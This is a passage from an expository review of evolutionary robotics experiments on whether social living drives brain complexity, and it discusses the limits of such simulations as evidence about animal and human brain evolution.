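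Their paired robots with two neurons matched solitary robots with three, which shows that the last explanation is possible in principle. But the experimenters fixed the number of neurons, and an extra neuron carried no penalty, so the experiment did not test whether evolution would remove neurons once a partner was available. The researchers suggest starting with large-brained solitary robots and moving them into a social setting with smaller brains. If neurons used energy, as connections did for the foraging agents in changing seasons, the experiment could test whether evolution would shrink the network on its own.

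### What simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a cause is sufficient under stated conditions. For example, the simulation of sound-coupled discs showed that adding a partner and its sounds could raise neural entropy. The disc evolved alone served as a control. Animal evolution has no equivalent, because solitary species differ from social ones in many ways besides how social they are.

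Intelligence may have several causes, each sufficient on its own. Creatures evolved alone developed better bodies on rough ground, and animats evolved in moderately sized groups developed more complex brains. Even if both results are correct, they don't show which cause mattered for apes or octopuses. A negative result is still weaker evidence, because a population that fails to evolve an ability in ten runs might evolve it in the eleventh or with a different controller.

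To move from possible causes to likely ones, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles recommend modelling rival explanations, deriving measurable predictions from each and keeping the model that best fits the data. Researchers have used this approach to establish that humans are changing the climate. More detailed predictions make it easier to choose between models, because two models that predict the same adult brain size may still predict different patterns of growth in childhood.

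The brain model makes predictions in kilograms and years, which researchers can compare with fossils and living people. Most of the robot experiments predict nothing so specific about animals, but Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues hypothesize that social insects may have more complex neural activity than solitary ones despite having smaller brains. The ant study cannot test this, because Perl and colleagues measured energy use in brains removed from the ants, whereas the robots' additional complexity lasted only while they interacted.

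The robots' brains are also extremely small. Adding a third neuron to a two-neuron controller makes it 50% larger and allows new kinds of activity, so we can infer little from the result about a slightly larger mushroom body or neocortex. Most of the robots' neurons also use no energy, whereas the energy that brain tissue uses is central to nearly every explanation of brain size in animals.

Selecting for neural entropy also assumes that complexity is useful, something a theory of intelligence has to explain. Experiments in worlds without a set goal avoid this assumption, but they have not included a condition in which agents evolve alone.

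Many experiments are also short. The creatures on rough ground evolved for about ten generations, and the discs for up to 2,000. The genus *Homo* originated 2.8 million years ago, which is about 120,000 generations at 23 years each. Simione and Nolfi's predators and prey evolved for more generations than that, but in populations of 80 with controllers of a fixed size.

Finally, most evolved robots start with a finished body and a network that never changes, so company cannot shape their brains as they grow, as it may have done in the cichlids. They also don't pass on knowledge that later generations can add to. In the model of human evolution, large brains depended on learning that continued to bring benefits, which culture may have provided. Experiments that compare robots evolved alone with robots evolved in pairs leave out these effects of company.
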